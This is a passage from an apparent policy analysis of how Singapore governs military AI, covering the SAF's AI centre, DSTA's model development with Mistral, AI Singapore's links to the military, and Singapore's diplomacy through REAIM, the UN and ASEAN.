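The Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) also have an AI centre, launched in 2024. Its head, Shawn Kan, said one of its main tasks is to enable "safe, reliable and robust" AI across the forces, which repeats three of MINDEF's four principles. The centre's broader job is to develop AI, cloud computing and 5G. If it also decides when a system is ready for use, it will be judging technology it was set up to promote. Civilian policy has begun to address that conflict of interest by using independent testing firms and, now, accrediting them. The SAF may also have separate reviewers, but it has not publicly described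 any.

DSTA's newer work with Mistral includes the most specific public commitment to governance research. The partners will build AI agents and develop methods to "evaluate, monitor and govern such systems", according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. IMDA's October guide addresses much the same problem for companies. The partners have so far announced only their intention and have not said what they will measure.

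There appears to be no public record of anyone using AI Verify or Singapore AISI's methods on a military system. Unannounced use is possible, but officials who want to present a single national approach would have a reason to mention it.

Some of the civilian tests would be useful to the SAF almost unchanged, such as the exercise with South Korea on data leaks. An agent that orders spare parts for a brigade and can also read where its units are might copy a unit's position into the delivery instructions it sends to a commercial supplier. A company's agent could leak customers' addresses in the same way, and the test would check for the same mistake.

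Other tests would give the wrong result for a military system. Many civilian safety tests count a model's refusal to help with violence as a success, but a military planning aid that refused to discuss an ambush would be useless. DSTA would need a test that separates lawful requests from unlawful ones. The test might check that the aid helps plan an attack on an ammunition depot but objects to one on a working hospital. Writing such a test requires military lawyers as well as engineers, and Singapore AISI has no published role in this work.

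### AI Singapore and the military's language models

AI Singapore is the clearest institutional link between the civilian and defence sides. The National Research Foundation launched it, and IMDA is one of the agencies behind it. On 13 May 2023, AI Singapore signed an agreement with the Digital and Intelligence Service, which the SAF had created the year before as its fourth service.

Most of the agreement concerns training and recruitment. According to MINDEF's *AI Singapore and the Digital and Intelligence Service Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), AI Singapore's courses would help train the service's personnel, and its apprentices would work on military projects and might get jobs there. AI Singapore would also tell students about national service and careers in the new force. In return, the service would get help applying techniques such as large language models and bringing them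 into SAF operations.

AI Singapore's senior director of AI governance, Simon Chesterman, witnessed the signing, but the ministry's account of the agreement mentions no common rules, ethical review or testing procedure. In *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Heng Chee How*, Heng (2023) described the agreement's scope as "talent identification, professional upskilling, data strategy and AI development". Earlier in the speech, he acknowledged a growing need to govern AI for ethics, safety and security, but he did not say that the agreement would help to meet it.

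The second link is technical. In March 2025 MINDEF, DSTA and DSO announced that they would develop generative AI with Mistral to help the SAF make sense of information and plan missions. According to the announcement, carried by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, AI Singapore would support the work "for the local operating context". Mistral (2026) described the project in nearly the same terms in April 2026.

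According to Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI*, DSO wanted to be able to train its own language models and run them on its own premises, so that it would not depend on an outside supplier. It had trained models before, but lacked experience at scale with the "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides a model into many specialised parts and uses only some of them for each piece of text. DSO and Mistral engineers built such a model together, using training data that included language content obtained through AI Singapore. A civilian programme thus contributed material to a model intended for military use, which is a much firmer connection than any resemblance between sets of principles.

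Mistral says the model led its class on tests of Southeast Asian languages and met DSO's performance threshold for operational use. Both results measure ability, and the company reports no tests of the model's reliability under attack, its tendency to leak data or its response to unlawful requests, although a defence laboratory would not usually publish such tests in a customer case study. The partners have since moved on to small reasoning models that can run on autonomous systems in the field, where people may have less time to step in when a model makes a mistake.

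Mistral also does not describe any conditions that AI Singapore attached to its language content. A simple condition could, for instance, have required DSO to test the finished model for certain failures or keep it out of targeting. That would have been shared governance, because a civilian body would have had a say in how the military used what it supplied. As far as the public record shows, AI Singapore provided training, recruits and data, and the defence side kept the decisions about use.

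Ng said in 2025 that the National University of Singapore leads a laboratory on defence AI with France's national research centre. Researchers from the university also contributed to both editions of the *Consensus*. The Cyber Security Agency runs an annual exercise with the Digital and Intelligence Service to train other public agencies in protecting critical infrastructure. Civilian and defence staff have plenty of chances to learn from each other through these links. An engineer who moved from AI Singapore to the SAF could bring good testing habits, which in a small country may matter more than any formal agreement but would leave almost no trace in public documents.

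## Singapore's diplomacy on military AI

Singapore has accepted more detailed language on military AI in international texts than MINDEF has published at home. Since 2023 it has endorsed four such texts, none of them legally binding. Three came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, and the other is a US-led declaration.

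### From The Hague to A Coruña

More than 50 countries endorsed the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. The military analyst Manoj Harjani writes in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the call was very broad and mainly encouraged further dialogue among a wide range of participants. The organisers wanted a wider discussion than the existing talks on autonomous weapons, so the summits also cover software such as planning aids.

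In the same year, Singapore endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is more specific. Its endorsers agree that military AI should have well-defined uses, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, and that forces should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for instance by deactivating a system. Singapore thus made a political commitment that covers deactivation, which it had left out of its own principles two years earlier.

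Singapore took on a larger role in 2024. In February it hosted REAIM's consultations for Asia, where representatives of 15 countries discussed the difficulties of using AI in their armed forces, according to MINDEF. In September it co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul, with South Korea, the Netherlands, Kenya and the United Kingdom. More than 60 countries endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action. Harjani considers three of its points especially important: people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, states should review whether new military AI is lawful, and they should govern the data it depends on.

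The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In its *Pathways to Action*, REAIM invites states to take some fairly concrete steps at home:

- train operators before they use a system in operations;
- tie each system to the uses for which engineers have tested it;
- keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents;
- carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare;
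- name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

It recommends that states share policies and methods of review where national security allows, hold joint exercises, and consider crisis-communication arrangements in case an AI system causes an unintended escalation.

If the SAF followed the recommendation on tested uses, engineers would have to test the brigade's supply-route software for targeting before an officer could use it for shelling. The text still leaves each country to decide who approves the new use, but it gives more guidance on such a case than MINDEF's published principles do.

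However, the *A Coruña Declaration* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsing countries, down from more than 60 for the Seoul text, although others may still join. Singapore and the Philippines are the only endorsers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Brunei, which backed the Seoul text, is not on the list, and neither are the United States and China.

### What "aligned" meant in Seoul

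One reason Ng, then defence minister, gave for endorsing the Blueprint in 2024 was that it was "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint". Earlier in the same remarks, he had used "national blueprint" to mean National AI Strategy 2.0, which he said the prime minister had highlighted at an AI summit in Seoul that May. He was thus citing a largely civilian plan as a reason for a military commitment, and few official statements express the idea of a single national approach so directly.

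The strategy does not discuss defence, so the Blueprint can match it only in general aims, such as making AI trustworthy. The Blueprint overlaps more with MINDEF's principles, particularly on accountability and testing, but those principles do not cover nuclear weapons, legal reviews or the degree of human involvement. "Aligned" is fair in the sense that nothing in the Blueprint contradicts Singapore's policy, but the word could mislead readers into thinking that Singapore had already adopted equivalent rules.

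Singapore had also hosted consultations that contributed to the Blueprint, so some of the resemblance may have come from its own suggestions. If Singapore endorsed the Blueprint because it already agreed with the text, the government probably did not expect to change much.

### Does the 2026 text answer Harjani?

Harjani welcomed the Blueprint as a step towards shared norms but argued that it would achieve little without implementation. He found no guidance on how to carry it out, no institution to support the work and no commitment of resources. He suggested that each of the five co-hosts lead a working group and that the regional consultations become permanent. He also suggested that endorsing countries pay to expand the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body set up by the Netherlands.

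The A Coruña text partly addresses the complaint about guidance. A defence ministry could turn the text's list of national steps into a work plan, starting with procurement contracts that specify tests and records. But many of the steps are loosely worded. States should "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command, and they have no deadline for reporting what they have done.

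Harjani's criticism still holds on institutions and money. REAIM takes note of the commission's report but gives the commission no new task. It promotes regional centres and knowledge-sharing for developing countries without naming a funder. It does not create the working groups he proposed.

How much this matters depends on the country. A smaller or poorer force may have nobody who can review a targeting system, and it would need more than encouragement to change that. Singapore has defence laboratories and engineers, so it could carry out most of the list without outside help. The better test for Singapore is whether MINDEF acts on what it endorsed. Five months after the summit, Joseph Leong, the ministry's top civil servant, spoke about accountability for AI agents without mentioning a focal point or any other step from the A Coruña text.

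Harjani thought Singapore was well placed to lead in Southeast Asia, but that it faced the challenges of persuading more neighbours to endorse the Blueprint and helping them build capacity. He also warned that ASEAN's preference for non-interference would make shared work on legal reviews difficult. Since he wrote, the number of endorsements from the region has fallen from three at Seoul to two at A Coruña.

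### A preference for the United Nations

Singapore belongs to the core group behind a United Nations resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea first put forward in 2024. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) said that year that the resolution would complement other forums. Lim (2025) reiterated Singapore's support a year later in *Statement by Brandon Lim, First Secretary at the General Debate*. He argued that military AI often develops faster than governments can agree how to govern it, and that discussions on guardrails should be inclusive.

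The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the second resolution in November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Singapore voted in favour, as did the rest of ASEAN and China, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The full Assembly then adopted it by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported.

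Several of Singapore's neighbours are therefore willing to discuss military AI at the UN but have not endorsed REAIM's recommendations. They may object to the recommendations or prefer a forum that includes all states. Voting to continue talks also commits a state to less than endorsing specific steps does.

Singapore would like the UN to go further. In its 2025 submission, it said it would be "favourably disposed" to an open-ended working group on military AI, which any member state could join. It wanted technologists, military planners and lawyers to take part as well as diplomats.

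Singapore's experience with cybersecurity probably influenced this preference. It chaired a UN working group on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025, which ended with a report that all states accepted and an agreement to create a permanent forum. In *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, Zaqy Mohamad (2025) described this outcome to a defence audience as a landmark. The voluntary norms that states had already agreed on for cyberspace gave them something specific to discuss. Military AI has principles and recommendations from several groups of countries, but no equivalent norms that all UN members accept.

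So far the UN has taken a smaller step, the informal exchanges provided for in the 2025 resolution. States and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). According to *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis by the Geneva security centre GCSP, these exchanges could lead to a consolidated forum, but the great powers' reluctance to make norms together will be an obstacle.

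Three weeks later Josephine Teo, the digital minister, spoke in the same city at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as reported in GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. The UN secretary-general warned there that powerful civilian chips were moving to the battlefield. The UN discusses military AI and broader AI governance in separate meetings, much as Singapore handles them in separate ministries, even though military and civilian AI may depend on the same chips and models.

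In September 2025 Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, also addressed the Security Council, of which Singapore is not a member. He argued that deterrence assumes each side is dealing with human beings who have inhibitions and value life. That assumption may fail if governments hand strategic decisions to AI, and in the worst case the failure could involve nuclear weapons. MINDEF's four defence principles do not cover this danger. They concern whether a particular system works properly, but interactions between two reliable systems on opposing sides could still lead to war.

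He proposed that the Council use AI in its own work, such as conflict prevention and peacekeeping. He also proposed that it serve as a place to build confidence between states and treat AI incidents as possible threats to peace. He did not rule out the Council having a role in coordinating responses. For example, if two navies' automated warning systems each wrongly flagged the other navy's exercise as an attack, the Council might help both governments establish what had happened before either retaliated. However, any of the Council's five permanent members could veto formal action on an incident involving its own forces, which is an obvious weakness of the proposal.

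### Autonomous weapons

Singapore treats autonomous weapons separately from the wider subject of military AI. In 2024 it joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In *Statement by Ariel Koh, Delegate to the 80th UN General Assembly*, Koh (2025) calls the treaty's expert group in Geneva "the appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it hopes states will agree on "the elements of an instrument" to govern these weapons.

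The word "instrument" could mean either a treaty or a voluntary text. Singapore affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and it supports developing that law further, but neither statement commits it to a ban.

The talks have moved in roughly the direction Singapore wanted. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In November 128 states agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban, and Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement,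 which left open whether future measures would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Members of the convention decide by consensus. This keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, which matters to a small state like Singapore that would gain little from rules those powers ignored. It also allows a few of them to block what everyone else wants. Singapore will have to say more about its own position during the drafting, because states writing an instrument must discuss what it should require and whether it should bind them.

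### The ASEAN guide and the defence ministers

Singapore's civilian ideas have had the most influence within ASEAN. ASEAN's 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* uses the same four areas of practice and the same three arrangements for human involvement as Singapore's Model Framework. The guide names the framework as an earlier example and includes case studies from Singapore's Smart Nation Group and Ministry of Education. It is voluntary and includes a template for assessing risk.

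The guide is for "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". It is unclear whether "non-" applies only to "military" or to "dual-use" as well. For example, an Indonesian port company might build a camera system that detects small boats at night, which a navy also wants to buy. If "non-" applies only to "military", the guide covers the system because it has both civilian and military uses. The guide would exclude the system if "non-" also applies to "dual-use". The first reading is more natural grammatically. It also makes more sense in practice, because the port still needs to manage the system's civilian risks.

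Even on that reading, the guide would help the company develop and sell the camera but would not help the navy decide whether to fire at what it detects. Miguel Alberto Gomez, writing in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* (2025), concludes that the guide "does not directly address" AI in defence. He calls for clear ASEAN guidelines and notes that Singapore unveiled an AI decision-support system at a military exercise in 2024, the year the guide came out.

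Yet officials have cited ASEAN's civilian documents in speeches about military AI. In September 2025 Zaqy, a minister at MINDEF, told the Seoul Defense Dialogue that the guide and a later ASEAN roadmap were "critical foundations for trust and responsible adoption of AI". He then mentioned a joint statement on AI by ASEAN's defence ministers. About two weeks later, Balakrishnan told the Security Council that Singapore supported both the roadmap and the defence ministers' statement.

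Zaqy's speech is good evidence that MINDEF wants other countries to see civilian and military governance as connected. However, he introduced the defence statement as a separate initiative and did not say that armed forces should follow the guide. The speech is also not evidence that the SAF uses the guide's risk template or that anyone has adapted the template for weapons.

The defence ministers adopted their statement in Penang in February 2025, the first on military AI from their forum. They committed to accountable and responsible use, and to exchanging information, best practices and lessons. The civilian guide includes a risk template that companies can fill in, but what Singapore and others have reported of the defence statement includes nothing as practical for military officers.

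The institutions are also separate, with ASEAN's working group on AI governance in its economic community and the defence ministers in its political and security community. In an August 2025 paper for RSIS, Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman proposed exchanges between the two on the risks and responsible use of AI. He also suggested that joint exercises could help the region agree on a minimum level of human oversight, or on warning neighbours before deploying drones near maritime borders. These measures would be modest, but the drone warning could prevent a patrol from mistaking a neighbour's surveillance flight for an attack.

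Singapore will chair the defence ministers' meeting in 2027 and could use that role to take up such ideas. But the plans Leong announced in July 2026 are about cybersecurity. Singapore wants ASEAN's defence establishments to agree on how to implement 11 UN norms for cyberspace, and it will host the first ASEAN regional cyber exercise. It will also strengthen the defence ministers' cybersecurity and information centre, which the ministers' AI statement names as a place to build knowledge of AI. This may help indirectly, but Leong listed no rules or guidelines specific to AI.

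The cyber plan shows how a civilian commitment can reach the armed forces. ASEAN subscribed to the norms at a ministerial conference on cybersecurity in 2018. Its digital ministers later endorsed a checklist for implementing them, and Singapore now wants the defence sector to write its own guidelines. Each stage has a public commitment that outsiders can compare with the previous one. ASEAN could treat AI the same way, with defence officials keeping the parts of the civilian guide that suit military use and replacing the rest, but Singapore has not announced such a plan.

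### Civilian methods and the laws of war

In its diplomacy on both civilian and military AI, Singapore prefers voluntary texts, tries to include as many countries as possible, and invites researchers and companies as well as officials. It also volunteers to host meetings, which gives a small state some influence over the agenda. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research and the REAIM consultations for Asia both came from this approach.

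Singapore has developed more practical guidance for civilian AI than for military AI. It can offer other countries civilian frameworks, case studies and testing software that they can use immediately. Its military diplomacy has produced meetings, endorsements and recommendations, but nothing comparable to AI Verify. Secrecy explains part of the difference, but an unclassified checklist for testing a logistics agent would reveal little and would fit the sharing of methods that Singapore endorsed at A Coruña.

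Voluntary texts also have a different legal role in each field. Civilian guidance often covers areas where Parliament has not yet set specific rules for AI, whereas binding rules already apply in war. An officer who shells a school without taking feasible precautions may violate international humanitarian law, whatever the AI recommended and whether or not the officer's government endorsed a REAIM text. REAIM's recommendations on training, testing and records are useful mainly because they help forces obey that law and help investigators identify violations.

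Legal reviews are an exception, because a voluntary text may go further than Singapore's treaty obligations. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to conduct these reviews, but Singapore does not appear to be a party. Lawyers disagree over whether customary law imposes the same duty on other states. By endorsing the A Coruña text, Singapore has at least given such reviews political support, although the text qualifies them as "consistent with applicable international legal obligations".

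Even a willing government would find the reviews hard to carry out. Harjani notes that few countries have the capacity, that the protocol does not explain how to do a review, and that AI is not a discrete object like a missile. A lawyer can examine a shell once and approve it for years. But if engineers retrain a targeting model every month, the lawyer needs to know which changes are large enough to require a new review, and neither the protocol nor the REAIM text sets that threshold.
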